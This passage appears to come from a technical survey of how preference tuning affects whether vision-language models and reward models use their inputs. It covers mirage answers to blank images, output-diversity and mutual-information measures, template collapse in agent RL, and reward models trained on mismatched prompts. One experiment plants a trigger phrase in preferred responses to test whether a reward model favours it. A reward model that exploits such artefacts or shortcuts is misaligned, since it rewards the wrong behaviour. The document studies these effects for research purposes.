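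Other signs of the habit in models without multimodal preference tuning are more tentative. In *PEA-DPO*, Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026) used 200 samples to compare a LLaVA model's internal representations of original images and of copies with key content removed. The two sets largely overlapped, both in the base model and after DPO, which suggests that DPO did not create the problem. But the overlap does not prove that the model treats an image and its damaged copy alike, because each pair could differ consistently by an amount that is small compared with the variety among images.

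In *Towards Harmless Multimodal Assistants with Blind Preference Optimization*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) took ten unsafe requests that LLaVA had handled correctly and replaced each image with a harmless one. In a question about crossing a border, for example, they replaced drugs with a suitcase. LLaVA wrongly treated five of the ten harmless requests as unsafe. It had received no safety training on images, and Li and colleagues suggest that it inherited a sensitivity to certain phrases from its underlying language model.

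Less is known about what preference tuning adds. *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026) compares Qwen2.5-VL-7B before and after DPO on questions where an image and a text supply conflicting evidence. When the evidence came in one order, the model already favoured the text, and DPO strengthened that tendency considerably. In the other order, it favoured the image, and DPO weakened that tendency slightly. But the 1,834 training pairs rewarded the factually correct answer over the false one shown in the image, so they directly trained the model not to rely on images. The result shows that preference tuning can shift a model away from its visual input when the pairs reward this, but it doesn't show what effect ordinary pairs have.

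In the 2024 experiment, ordinary DPO raised Bunny's score from 0.83 to 1.50 on questions with a false premise about the image. Ignoring the image should lower scores most on these questions, so the increase does not fit the idea that DPO made the model ignore images more, although the category has only about a dozen questions. There is stronger evidence that these habits exist before preference tuning than that preference tuning worsens them. A cleaner test would ask the same questions with and without images, before and after DPO on ordinary pairs, much as Ye and colleagues did for reinforcement learning.

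### Why a blank input is hard to interpret

Training data rarely include questions about missing images. Ahmed and colleagues point out that the usual training loss then does not depend on how the model would respond to such an input. Its response is a by-product of training on other inputs. They suggest that the model responds as if it had filled in the most likely image given the question. A confident answer to a blank image may show what the model does in an unfamiliar situation but very little about how it treats a normal photograph.

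Mirage rates depend on how a test withholds the right image, so blank images don't simply measure how much a model ignores its input. The untuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B produced mirages for 74% of blank images, 38% of wrong images from the same domain and 24% of wrong images from a different domain. A check against human labels found that the automatic judge overcounts mirages somewhat. Training on blank images can also make the blank-image test useless. When Ahmed and colleagues added blank images to the training data, with a refusal as the correct answer, the mirage rate fell to zero on blank images but was still 92% on wrong images. The model had learned to recognise a blank image, but not to check whether a real one matched the question.

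The prompt's wording also affects accuracy when the image is missing. Asadi and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 the same questions without images, either saying nothing about the absence or telling the model that the image had been removed and asking for its best guess. Accuracy was lower on all three benchmarks when the model was told the image was missing. They infer that the model works in a different mode when it responds as if an image were present, but the added instruction could instead make it more cautious. Either way, a benchmark designer who screens out guessable questions by asking a model to guess will miss some of them.

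### Equal scores can hide different answers

Two models can each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly, yet on as many as 40 of those questions one may be right and the other wrong. Similar scores with and without images therefore do not show that the images made no difference.

On MMHalBench, DPO changed Bunny's overall score by only 0.17, but its score on questions about the environment of a scene rose from 2.25 to 4.25. Its scores fell from 2.17 to 1.42 on comparison questions and from 3.92 to 3.25 on attribute questions. Each category is small, so some of the change is noise. But the published comparison between training with and without images is based on the overall score, where changes like these can cancel out.

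Ye and colleagues tested for such changes directly with 600 pairs of coordinate plots that shared a question but had different correct answers. They counted a pair as solved only if the model answered correctly for both plots. After training on gray canvases, accuracy with real plots fell by only 0.028, or about 17 pairs. But each of the three runs failed 45 to 51 pairs that the starting model had solved, so each must have solved around 30 that the starting model had failed. The losses followed a pattern, with 40 individual answers in the pairs that got worse being wrong in all three runs. In 39 of those cases, all three runs gave the same wrong answer.

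A rising score on one test can also hide a loss on another. When Ye and colleagues trained the model on real figures for 400 steps and let its vision component change, its geometry accuracy rose from 0.175 to about 0.44, but its accuracy on the plot pairs fell from 0.455 to about 0.41.

Comparing a model's answers with and without the image helps, but it cannot fully settle whether the model used the image. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) label a response mirage-like if the model gives the same answer in similar words without the image, and grounded if the model says without the image that it needs one. If the model answers confidently both times but gives different answers, they label the case ambiguous, because the presence of any image might have triggered a different guess. Matching answers are also inconclusive. A model that guesses a bus is red without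 the photograph may look carefully at the photograph when it has it and give the same answer.

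## Comparing a tuned model's outputs across many inputs

Blank images are rare in training data, so a model's answer to one is hard to interpret. Researchers can avoid this by leaving every input intact and checking whether the outputs differ from one input to the next. This method also works for text-only prompts, where there may be nothing sensible to remove.

### Diversity for one input and across inputs

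Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) made an early comparison of this kind in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They used versions of LLaMA-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, trained either to summarise Reddit posts or to follow instructions. They sampled 16 responses to each of 500 inputs and calculated two diversity scores. The per-input score is the diversity among the 16 responses to one input, averaged over the inputs. The across-input score is the diversity among 500 responses, one for each input.

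They measured diversity in three ways. The first counts distinct sequences of one to five words, with a correction for length. The second uses Sentence-BERT, a network that turns a text into a vector meant to represent its meaning, and takes one minus the average cosine similarity between the vectors. The third uses a natural language inference (NLI) model, which predicts whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, and gives a higher score to responses that contradict each other more.

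For summaries, RLHF greatly lowered the per-input scores on the first two metrics compared with supervised fine-tuning alone. It also lowered the across-input scores on those metrics, but by much less. The NLI score did not differ meaningfully, either per input or across inputs. Initial experiments on instruction following found no meaningful differences on any metric, perhaps because the metrics suit short texts and these responses were long.

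Kirk and colleagues interpret the small across-input drop as mode collapse, meaning the model leans towards one style of text whatever the input. They doubt that the reward model alone caused it, because when they used the same reward model to pick the best of 16 summaries from the supervised model, across-input diversity on the first two metrics stayed the same or rose. But picking the best of 16 multiplies the probability of any response by at most 16, and RLHF has no such limit. A response-only preference in the reward model could therefore have little effect on best-of-16 selection and a large effect on RLHF.

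### Diversity among usable outputs

A model can score well on diversity by writing nonsense, so Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) count only outputs of adequate quality in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*. They gave Llama models and their tuned versions 108 open-ended programming tasks and sampled 32 programs for each. They considered a program valid if it ran without errors and returned a result on every test case, and treated two programs as the same if their results matched on every test case.

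By this standard, preference-tuned models were more diverse than supervised ones, although their code was less varied in wording and structure. The gain came from higher-quality outputs. Suppose a supervised model writes 10 valid programs out of 32, of which 8 behave differently, and a preference-tuned model writes 24 valid programs out of 32, of which 12 behave differently. The tuned model repeats itself more among its valid programs, as Shypula and colleagues found, but still produces more distinct ones. For code, the increase was clear for models trained with reinforcement learning but not statistically significant for those trained with DPO. In creative writing, where another model judged quality and similarity, both kinds of tuning raised the score.

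Shypula and colleagues compared only responses to the same prompt, so their finding qualifies the per-input result from 2023 but not the across-input one. Most later studies of where diversity is lost also compare only responses to the same prompt. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) sorted ten answers to each of 200 questions into groups of similar wording and found an average of 9.26 groups for a base model and 3.58 for its tuned version. The tuned version had been through both instruction tuning and preference tuning, so this comparison can't separate their effects. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, tested models after each stage and found that answers to open-ended questions were already very similar after instruction tuning, and that DPO made them only slightly more so. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) found that the stage at which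 diversity is lost varies. Its "Think" models, trained to reason at length, lost most of their diversity in supervised training, while its "Instruct" models lost it in DPO.

None of these studies shows that a model has stopped using its input, because the bus model that is always right also gives the same answer whenever it is shown the same photograph.

### Why across-input diversity is not mutual information

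The across-input score comes closer to measuring input dependence, but it measures the total variety of responses. It corresponds to H(Y) in the identity H(Y) = I(X;Y) + H(Y|X), so it can fall because responses depend less on the input, which lowers I(X;Y), or because responses to the same input become more alike, which lowers H(Y|X). It can also be high when input dependence is zero, as with the coin-flip model.

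The two scores are more informative together. For entropies, the change in mutual information is the change in across-input entropy minus the change in per-input entropy. A similar rule holds for the Sentence-BERT scores if each vector has length 1, so that cosine similarity is the dot product. Let μ_x be the average vector of the responses to input x, and μ the average over all inputs. With many samples,

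per-input diversity = 1 − average of ‖μ_x‖²

across-input diversity = 1 − ‖μ‖²

and the second minus the first is the average of ‖μ_x − μ‖², which is how far the typical response moves as the input changes.

In the summarisation experiment, per-input diversity fell much more than across-input diversity, so the gap between them widened. By this measure, the summaries depended more on the posts after RLHF than before, even though Kirk and colleagues present the result as mode collapse. Both can be true, because the summaries may have drifted slightly towards a shared style while random variation among summaries of the same post shrank a great deal. The measure compares only average vectors and does not show whether a summary is accurate.

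Similar outputs across inputs may also be appropriate. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) compared 42 models on 30 queries and several paraphrases of each. The average similarity was 0.821 between responses to the same wording and 0.781 between responses to different wordings of the same query. A good model should respond similarly to paraphrases, because they ask for the same thing. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026), frontier models given little direction kept writing stories with the same few names, places and occupations, including a lighthouse keeper called Elias. The stories lack variety, but a model that reuses a name isn't disregarding an instruction if the request didn't specify one.

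### Scoring each response against every prompt

*RAGEN-2*, published in April 2026, estimates mutual information more directly. Wang and colleagues take a batch of P prompts and sample G responses to each. The responses are reasoning traces, the text that an agent writes before it acts. They then calculate how likely the model would have been to write each trace if it had received each of the other prompts in the batch. For the k-th response to prompt i, scored under prompt j, the entry in the scoring matrix is

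L(i, k, j) = log π( y_{i,k} | x_j )

The matched score of a response is its entry under its own prompt, L(i, k, i). The mixture score is the log of its average probability over all the prompts:

log( (1/P) · Σ_j exp L(i, k, j) )

The matched score minus the mixture score, averaged over responses, estimates the mutual information between prompts and responses. A simpler measure is retrieval accuracy, the share of responses that are more likely under their own prompt than under any other. If responses don't depend on their prompts, retrieval accuracy falls to the chance level of 1/P for P prompts, which is 1.56% for 64 prompts.

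A small example has three prompts, photographs of a red, a blue and a green bus, and one response to each. The entries are base-2 logs of the probability of the whole response, so −10 means one chance in 1,024:

| Model | Response written for | Score under red | Score under blue | Score under green | Matched minus mixture | Best match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | Red bus | −10 | −14 | −15 | 1.46 | Red |
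| Healthy | Blue bus | −16 | −12 | −15 | 1.34 | Blue |
| Healthy | Green bus | −13 | −14 | −11 | 1.13 | Green |
| Collapsed | Red bus | −10.0 | −9.9 | −10.1 | −0.00 | Blue |
| Collapsed | Blue bus | −12.1 | −12.0 | −12.2 | 0.10 | Blue |
| Collapsed | Green bus | −10.9 | −11.1 | −11.0 | −0.00 | Red |

For the first row, the average probability is (2⁻¹⁰ + 2⁻¹⁴ + 2⁻¹⁵)/3, whose log is −11.46. The matched score is −10, so the difference is 1.46 bits. The healthy model has a retrieval accuracy of 3 out of 3 and an estimated mutual information of 1.31 bits. The collapsed model has a retrieval accuracy of 1 out of 3, which is chance level, and an estimated mutual information of 0.03 bits.

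The matched scores are −10, −12 and −11 for both models. The usual estimate of per-input entropy is minus their average, so it is 11 bits for both and can't be used to distinguish them.

The difference between the two scores can't exceed log P, where P is the number of prompts, because the mixture includes the response's own prompt. This limits the estimate to 1.58 bits with three prompts and 3 bits with eight, however closely a long response follows its input. In some versions, Wang and colleagues also divide the scores by the number of tokens. This makes long and short traces easier to compare, but the result is no longer a mutual information in bits per response. They describe these measures as proxies.

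Retrieval can also succeed for superficial reasons. If an agent copies the position of every box from its prompt and then writes the same plan each time, the copied part is enough to identify the prompt. High retrieval accuracy therefore shows that some of the text depends on the input, but not necessarily the useful part.

The mixture score tests the model only on familiar inputs. *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* (2026) instead compares a response's probability given the prompt with its probability without one. This takes less computation because it needs no other prompts, but the probability without a prompt may differ from the average over real prompts, and a missing prompt, like a blank image, is an unfamiliar input. Contextual Preference Gain also depends on a version of the input with something removed.

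*InfoPO* (2025) shows that DPO can be derived as maximising a different mutual information, the one between a response and its label as preferred or rejected, given the prompt. A model can score highly on this quantity by favouring "red" for every photograph, as long as "red" is always the response labelled as preferred.

### Template collapse in agent training

Wang and colleagues trained models, mostly Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters, on tasks including Sokoban (a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets), FrozenLake (a navigation game on slippery ice), arithmetic, web shopping and writing code. The rewards came from the tasks, not from human preferences. In Sokoban, the agent earned 1 point for each box placed on a target and 10 for finishing the puzzle, and lost 0.1 for each action.

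Without any countermeasure, retrieval accuracy fell early in training while the entropy of the reasoning stayed high, a pattern called template collapse. Task success declined only later, so the fall in retrieval accuracy could serve as a warning. Checking whether outputs followed the required format did not help detect the collapse, because some runs with almost perfect formatting had low input dependence.

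The team also compared runs that differed in how they regularised and filtered training. The best of the mutual-information measures had a rank correlation of +0.39 with task success, while the correlations for the entropy measures were between −0.11 and −0.14. Entropy therefore barely predicted task success and, if anything, higher entropy went with worse results.

A correlation of 0.39 is still modest, and some runs are large exceptions. In one set of Sokoban experiments, the unfiltered run had a success rate of 17% and a retrieval accuracy of 0.54. Selecting prompts by response length raised retrieval accuracy to 0.91 but left success at 16%. The most successful run in the set reached 45% with a retrieval accuracy of only 0.36. Some of the correlation may also be indirect, because a change in training can improve both success and input dependence without one causing the other.

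### Low reward variance as a possible cause

Wang and colleagues explain template collapse as a problem of signal and noise. In this kind of reinforcement learning, the model makes several attempts at the same prompt, and training strengthens those that earn more than the average. With G attempts y_g, rewards R_g and average reward R̄, the part of the gradient that comes from the task is

g_task(x) = (1/G) · Σ_g (R_g − R̄) · ∇ log π(y_g|x)

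If every attempt earns the same reward, every bracket is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. When rewards differ only slightly, the gradient is small. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality makes this exact for the expected gradient:

‖g_task(x)‖ ≤ √Var(R|x) · √E‖∇ log π(y|x)‖²

The training objective also contains a KL penalty and an entropy bonus, which encourages varied output. Neither term depends on the reward. When the researchers sorted prompts into six groups by reward variance, the task gradient grew from the lowest group to the highest, while the gradient from these regularising terms stayed about the same. Regularisation therefore made up most of the update on low-variance prompts. The paper argues that this pushes the model towards text that is fluent and varied but unrelated to the prompt.

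Chance can also give two equally good attempts different rewards, for example because the ice happened to be slippery, and the update then carries no useful information. GRPO, a popular algorithm, divides the reward differences by their standard deviation, which amplifies this noise on prompts where rewards vary little.

The argument works better for the entropy bonus than for the KL penalty. Although the penalty ignores the reward, it pulls the model back to π_ref(y|x), which still depends on the input. With only the KL penalty, the bus model would return to answering correctly 80% of the time, with 0.28 bits of mutual information. Adding an entropy bonus of equal weight would make the best policy proportional to the square root of π_ref. That policy would answer correctly only 67% of the time, and its mutual information would fall to 0.08 bits even though its answers to each photograph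 would be more varied. Wang and colleagues themselves prove that a policy close enough to the reference model in KL has similar mutual information.

Their experiments on regularisation gave mixed results. In the main comparison, changing the strength of the KL or entropy term mostly altered entropy and had little effect on input dependence. But in an appendix, runs with either kind of regularisation kept their input dependence while the unfiltered baseline lost it, which is hard to reconcile with regularisation causing the loss.

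There is better evidence that low reward variance matters. The team divided the prompts in Sokoban into four groups by reward variance and trained a separate model on each:

| Prompts used for training | Task success | Input-dependence proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Highest variance | 21.1% | 0.95 |
| Second highest | 19.5% | 0.93 |
| Second lowest | 10.7% | 0.81 |
| Lowest variance | 11.0% | 0.73 |

This is an intervention, so it supports a causal link between the choice of prompts and both results. It does not show that regularisation connects them. Testing that would require training on low-variance prompts with the regularising terms switched off.

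A lemma in the paper describes how much a shared template would cost. Suppose that with probability α the model ignores the input and draws its response from a fixed distribution q(y), and otherwise responds as before:

π_α(y|x) = (1 − α) · π(y|x) + α · q(y)

If a model's response distribution for every input is mixed with the same distribution q, with weight α on q, the mutual information between inputs and responses is at most (1 − α) times the original. This follows from the convexity of KL divergence, because mixing q into both the response distribution for one input and the average distribution over all inputs brings the two closer together.

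If the bus model ignores its input half of the time and answers "red", its chance of answering "red" becomes 0.9 for the red bus and 0.6 for the blue bus. The mutual information falls from 0.28 bits to 0.09, well below the limit of 0.14. The lemma does not show that training produces such mixtures. For instance, it does not cover a response-only reward, which reweights the reference model's answers instead of mixing in a fixed distribution.

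### Filtering prompts by reward variance

The proposed remedy is to update the model only on prompts where its attempts earn clearly different rewards. At each step, the method calculates the reward variance of every prompt, ranks the prompts from highest to lowest, and keeps just enough of the highest-ranked ones to reach a chosen share of the total variance, usually 90%. If four prompts have variances of 6, 3, 0.8 and 0.2, the first two make up 90% of the total and the others are dropped. When more prompts have almost no variance, the filter drops more.

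The gains for the 3-billion-parameter model depended heavily on the task and the algorithm. For each task, the table gives the highest success rate reached during training, in percent, first without the filter and then with it:

| Task | PPO | DAPO | GRPO | Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 12.9 → 28.9 | 16.2 → 21.3 | 12.1 → 21.1 | 12.1 → 11.7 |
| FrozenLake | 67.0 → 77.9 | 66.8 → 68.9 | 70.9 → 67.9 | 23.2 → 23.8 |
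| MetaMathQA (mathematics) | 92.6 → 93.2 | 90.8 → 93.6 | 91.2 → 92.4 | 91.2 → 92.6 |
| Countdown (arithmetic) | 97.9 → 97.9 | 95.7 → 97.3 | 95.7 → 97.9 | 96.5 → 97.9 |

The largest improvement, from 19.5% to 79%, was for a model that received FrozenLake as an image. When GRPO got worse on FrozenLake, all prompts had similar reward variances, so the filter was discarding data almost at random. The filter stopped helping when the researchers made FrozenLake's movements 80% to 100% random, because the variance in rewards then came mostly from luck.

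Part of the filter's benefit may come from avoiding repetition. Each training step used 128 attempts. With 16 attempts at each of 8 Sokoban prompts, filtering raised success from 15.6% to 23.6%. One attempt at each of 128 prompts also reached 23.6%, without filtering. The best filtered arrangement, four attempts at each of 32 prompts, reached 27.4%, compared with 24.2% without the filter.

Filtering by reward variance also selects problems of suitable difficulty. If each attempt either passes or fails and the model passes with probability p, the reward variance is p(1 − p), which is largest when the model passes half of the time. *ReNCE* (2026) found that keeping only prompts with at least 50% wrong attempts worked significantly better than removing only those with no variance, and attributed this to learning from problems that are not too easy. A higher success rate after filtering is therefore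 weak evidence that the model depends on its input again.

Filtering reduces the time spent on updates. In the Sokoban tests, each training step took 26% to 41% less time. But the model still has to make all the attempts before the filter can reject any. *Prompts Live on an Arc* (2026) tries to avoid this work by predicting which prompts will be informative.

Part of the signal-to-noise account extends to preference tuning with a reward model. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that reinforcement learning can take longer to raise the reward when the reward model's scores for the policy's responses have lower variance. The proof doesn't establish what happens to input dependence. The account also doesn't apply directly to standard DPO, which trains on stored pairs and has no sampled rewards or separate penalty term.

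Even in RLHF, you can't tell from the reward variance whether the reward depends on the input. Suppose the bus model receives a reward of 1 for the correct colour and 0 for the wrong one. It is right 80% of the time, so the reward variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 for each photograph. Now suppose it receives 1 for "red" and 0 for "blue" whatever the photograph shows. It answers "red" 80% of the time for the red bus and 20% for the blue one, so the variance is again 0.16 for each. The filter would treat the two rewards identically, although the second would train the model to say "red" for every photograph instead of using the bus's colour.

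## Reward models tested and trained on swapped prompts

Swapping the prompt can show whether a reward depends on the input, which reward variance can't. A tester keeps two responses fixed, replaces their prompt with another and recalculates the reward margin between the responses. If the margin hardly changes, it comes mostly from the responses.

Mao and colleagues ran this test on the reward model QRM-Llama3-8B. They took response pairs from two of its training datasets and scored each pair under its own prompt and under prompts drawn at random from the same dataset. The margins between the two responses' scores under random prompts still centred on the margin under the original prompt.

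For most pairs, this is the wrong behaviour. If someone asks for a pancake recipe, "The bus is red" and "The bus is blue" are equally useless, so the margin between them should be close to zero. But some preferences should survive a change of prompt, since a polite answer is usually better than an insulting one whatever the question. The test also used pairs from the model's training data, and memorised scores could make the margins look more rigid than they would be on new pairs. Finally, a reward model rarely compares two off-topic responses in training, so a random prompt is an unfamiliar input, much like a blank image.

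### Splitting the margin into two parts

Mao and colleagues also estimate how much of each margin comes from the responses alone. They write the margin as a sum:

m(x, y₁, y₂) = d(y₁, y₂) + p(x, y₁, y₂)

Here d is the response-only margin, which is the same for every prompt, and p is the part that depends on the prompt. Many choices of d would satisfy this equation. They choose the one that leaves the model undecided on average once d has been subtracted:

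average over x of σ( m(x, y₁, y₂) − d ) = 1/2

Suppose a reward model gives "red" a margin of 3 over "blue" for the red bus and 1 for the blue bus. Then d is 2, because σ(3 − 2) and σ(1 − 2) average to 1/2. The prompt-related part of the margin is +1 for the red bus and −1 for the blue bus. The model has learned something about the colour of the bus, but its general preference for "red" is so strong that it still scores "red" above "blue" for the blue bus.

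The average falls steadily as d rises, so a binary search can find d without training another model. Suppose three photographs give margins of 4, 0 and 0. The average is 0.66 at d = 0, which is too high, and 0.37 at d = 2, which is too low, so d lies between 0 and 2. The search settles at about 0.98. This is lower than the mean margin of 1.33 because σ flattens out at large values, which reduces the effect of the one extreme margin.

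The average gives more weight to prompts that are more likely to have produced the two responses, so the split depends on the dataset as well as the reward model. If only one prompt could plausibly have produced a given pair, the average has a single term and d equals the whole margin, even if the reward depends strongly on that prompt. Mao and colleagues name a different limitation, that a real reward may not be a sum of two such parts. They therefore use d only to choose training examples and don't use the prompt-related part as a score.

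At each training step, their method calculates d for each pair in a batch, measured in favour of the preferred response, and sorts the values into a low and a high cluster. It updates the model only on pairs whose d is below a threshold, which is a moving average of the boundary between the clusters. It returns the other pairs to the pool to be reconsidered a limited number of times.

If d is −2, the model's general bias favours the rejected response, so raising the margin must either weaken that bias or make the model rely more on the prompt. If d is 5, the model may already rank the pair correctly because of its bias rather than the prompt, and further training could strengthen that bias.

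The method helped most clearly on data with a known flaw. In one training set, the preferred response was the longer one in 80% of pairs. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on this set in the usual way averaged 50.6 on RewardBench, where guessing scores 50. The new method raised the average to 55.8. On the mixture of original and reversed pairs described earlier, the method raised the average from 46.4 to 51.6, close to the 52.0 from training on the original pairs alone.

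The method also helped on 300,000 ordinary pairs, where the average rose from 72 to 82 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and from 66 to 75 for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. Greater use of the prompt may not explain the whole gain. The model often still ranks pairs with a low d wrongly, so the method also gives it more practice on difficult examples.

### RRM: training on mismatched responses

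In *RRM*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) changed the training data instead. Their robust reward model (RRM) learns from ordinary preference pairs and from responses paired with the wrong prompts.

The method starts from a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows show what influences what. The prompt and the two responses determine a quality signal S, which measures how much better one response serves the prompt. The two responses alone determine an artefact A, such as a difference in length or formatting. The preference label should depend on S and not on A, so no arrow should lead from A to the label.

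Ordinary preference data can't always show whether that arrow exists. Suppose the probability that annotators prefer the first response is σ(b·S + c·A), and that S and A are equal in every recorded pair. Then b = 1 with c = 0 gives the same predictions as b = 0 with c = 1, so a model that scores quality and a model that counts words fit the data equally well. Liu and colleagues prove this only for perfect correlation. When the correlation is weaker, pairs in which S and A differ can help distinguish the two models, but a reward model has to learn to compute S, whereas length is easy to detect.

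They add pairs in which quality and artefacts come apart. Each prompt keeps its own two responses and borrows both responses from two other examples, which makes six responses and 15 possible pairs. The labels follow three rules:

- If both responses belong to the prompt, the original label stands.
- If only one response belongs to the prompt, that response wins.
- If neither belongs to the prompt, the result is a tie.

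For each original pair, this gives eight mixed pairs, each with one borrowed response, and six ties. In the mixed pairs, every response wins four comparisons under its own prompt and loses four under other prompts, so a response-only reward gains nothing from them. Each original pair also reappears as a tie under two other prompts, and a tie counts as half a win for each response. Across the three labels, the preferred response therefore has two wins and the other has one. The response-only margin that best fits these labels is log 2, or about 0.69, while on the original pair alone it could grow without limit.

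Many of the new pairs were too easy to be useful. Liu and colleagues scored a random half of them with an ordinary reward model and kept those where its predicted probability was wrong by at least 0.2. The kept pairs and the original pairs together made a training set of 2.4 million examples.

In 2024 results with Gemma-2-9b-it, a 9-billion-parameter model, RRM raised average accuracy on RewardBench from 80.61% to 84.15%. Accuracy rose by 14 points on the benchmark's difficult chat questions but fell by 4 points on reasoning. The team then used each reward model to choose preference pairs for DPO. On AlpacaEval-2, where a language model compares answers with those of GPT-4, the tuned policy's length-controlled win rate was 33.46% with the ordinary reward model and 52.49% with RRM.

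Much of that improvement has to do with length. The length-controlled score adjusts for the judge's preference for long answers, and RRM's policy wrote answers that were 29% shorter on average. Without the adjustment, the win rate rose only from 41.07% to 43.31%. ODIN, which corrects only for length, reached a length-controlled win rate of 48.29%, a gain more than three quarters as large as RRM's.

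Another test shows that RRM affects more than length bias. Liu and colleagues added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 10% of the preferred responses in the training data. They then added it at random to some of a policy's answers and had each reward model pick the best of 8 or 64. RRM picked answers that began with the phrase less often than the ordinary reward model did.

### Off-topic responses and the topic shortcut

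A borrowed response is usually about something else entirely, so a model could learn to reject it by checking the topic. A simple reward shows that this would satisfy all of RRM's labels. Suppose the preferred response in every original pair is the longer one, and the reward is

- 4 for a longer response that is on topic,
- 2 for a shorter response that is on topic,
- 0 for any response that is off topic.

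This reward ranks the original pairs correctly, scores any on-topic response higher than a borrowed one and gives two borrowed responses the same score. Multiplying its scores by a large number brings the loss as close as desired to its minimum. Among on-topic responses, the reward depends only on length. If the prompt shows a blue bus, a long answer that calls the bus red would score higher than a short one that calls it blue. *RRM* proves that the added pairs remove the arrow from artefacts to the label, but this example shows that a trained model can fit every label and still rely on an artefact whenever the topic matches.

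Checking whether a response stays on topic is still useful, and ordinary reward models do not always do it well. In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) made two longer versions of helpful answers, one that stayed on topic and one that drifted slightly from the question. An ordinary reward model with 9 billion parameters preferred the on-topic version only 50.0% of the time, no better than chance. A slight drift is much harder to notice than a response taken from another prompt.

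Their own method, CARP, measures how much a response reveals about its prompt. A decoder takes features of the response and predicts a vector that represents the prompt. The score s is the squared distance between the predicted and actual vectors, so a low score means that the response reveals a lot. The training data include four responses to each prompt, to help the decoder ignore differences in style. The reward model's loss for each pair then becomes

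−log σ( m + k · (s_w − s_l) )

where m is the margin, s_w and s_l are the scores of the preferred and rejected responses, and k is a constant. If the preferred response reveals more about the prompt, the added term is negative, and the model has to learn a larger margin to reach the same loss.

With this loss, the reward model preferred the on-topic version 64.2% of the time. It also mostly stopped favoring longer responses. When a long and a short version had the same content, the ordinary model chose the short one 24.6% of the time and the CARP model chose it 48.0% of the time.

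The decoder's results support the objection that relevance and quality differ. It scored an original answer above a longer or more flattering rewrite 87.7% of the time, but it scored the annotators' preferred response above the rejected one only 48.7% of the time. Lu and colleagues see this as evidence that the score adds information missing from the labels. It also means that the score is almost no help in choosing between two on-topic responses. They acknowledge that it may favour a relevant but false response, and that a refusal to answer a harmful request can look off topic. They switched the added term off for extreme cases of this kind, but accuracy on safety questions still fell slightly, from 89.73 to 88.24.

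### Crome: better and worse answers to the same question

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) addresses the objection more directly. Its method, Crome, replaces the borrowed responses with on-topic ones that differ in quality. A language model lists the qualities that matter for a question, such as accuracy or clarity, then rewrites an answer to improve or worsen one of them. Crome labels the better version as preferred. Like RRM, it also places pairs of answers under unrelated questions and labels them as ties.

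The tie loss is −½ [ log σ(m) + log σ(−m) ], which is smallest when the margin m is zero. The ties clearly helped in Crome, where a version with only the improved and degraded answers did worse on both RewardBench and reWordBench, a test that rewords or reformats the text without changing its meaning. In RRM, removing the ties lowered the length-controlled win rate only from 52.49% to 51.73% and slightly raised the score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation. The ties probably mattered less in RRM because its borrowed responses already work against response-only rewards, while Crome has only the ties to do this.

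Crome makes the topic shortcut harder to exploit but doesn't remove it. A reward model could still fit all the labels by checking that a response is on topic and then scoring it without the prompt, though that score would now have to track accuracy and clarity instead of length. Accuracy can often be judged without the prompt, since "Paris is the capital of Spain" is false whatever the question. To rule out the shortcut, the data would need to include the same two responses under related prompts, with both responses on topic each time but the preference between them reversed.

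Several teams have compared their methods with RRM. The table gives average accuracy on RewardBench, in percent:

| Comparison | Ordinary reward model | RRM | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, Gemma 9B, pairwise | 80.6 | 84.2 | – |
| Srivastava and colleagues, Gemma 9B, pairwise | 81.2 | 82.5 | 87.8 (Crome) |
| Srivastava and colleagues, Gemma 9B, Bradley–Terry | 79.1 | 83.5 | 85.5 (Crome) |
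| Lu and colleagues, Gemma 9B, Bradley–Terry | 83.1 | 84.4 | 85.4 (CARP) |
| Mao and colleagues, Llama 8B, Bradley–Terry | 72 | 77 | 82 (selection by d) |

RRM beat the ordinary model in every comparison, including those run by other teams, which is good evidence that mismatched prompts help. The evidence that the newer methods are better than RRM is weaker, because each team tested its own method against its own version of RRM. Lu and colleagues, for instance, had to change how RRM handles ties. Crome's lead over RRM also depends on which model rewrites the answers. When Srivastava and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.0 Flash with the open model Gemma-3-27B, the lead fell from 5.3 points to 2.6 in the pairwise setting. In that setting, the reward model reads both responses together and predicts which one wins, instead of scoring each separately.

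These averages don't measure how much the rewards depend on the prompt. A reward model could rank many benchmark pairs correctly by judging the responses alone, so testing the finished models on swapped prompts would measure this dependence more directly.

Labelling mismatched pairs as ties may also erase preferences that should hold under most prompts, such as preferring a refusal over instructions for making a weapon. The evidence is mixed. RRM raised accuracy on safety questions from 78.5 to 83.9 in the original experiments but lowered it from 89.7 to 81.0 in experiments by Lu and colleagues.

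Other methods leave the prompt unchanged. *DynaCF* (2026) rewrites the preferred response to change its formatting, length or tone while keeping its content, and records how far the margin moves and whether the preference flips. This detects reliance on style, but a model could pass without using the prompt if it scored only the content of the response. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) divides the model's internal representation into causal and non-causal factors and calculates the reward from the causal ones. But if quality and artefacts always occur together in the training data, the data alone can't show which factors are causal.

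### Text-only shortcuts in multimodal reward models

Reward models that judge answers about images can take a similar shortcut by ignoring the image. Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *The Devil Is in the Details*, trained reward models from InternVL2-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on three preference datasets. They removed the images during training, testing or both. Accuracy on test pairs from the same dataset, in percent, hardly changed:

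| Images in training | Images in testing | VLFeedback | POVID | RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 87.1 | 100.0 | 87.0 |
| Yes | No | 82.5 | 98.8 | 84.3 |
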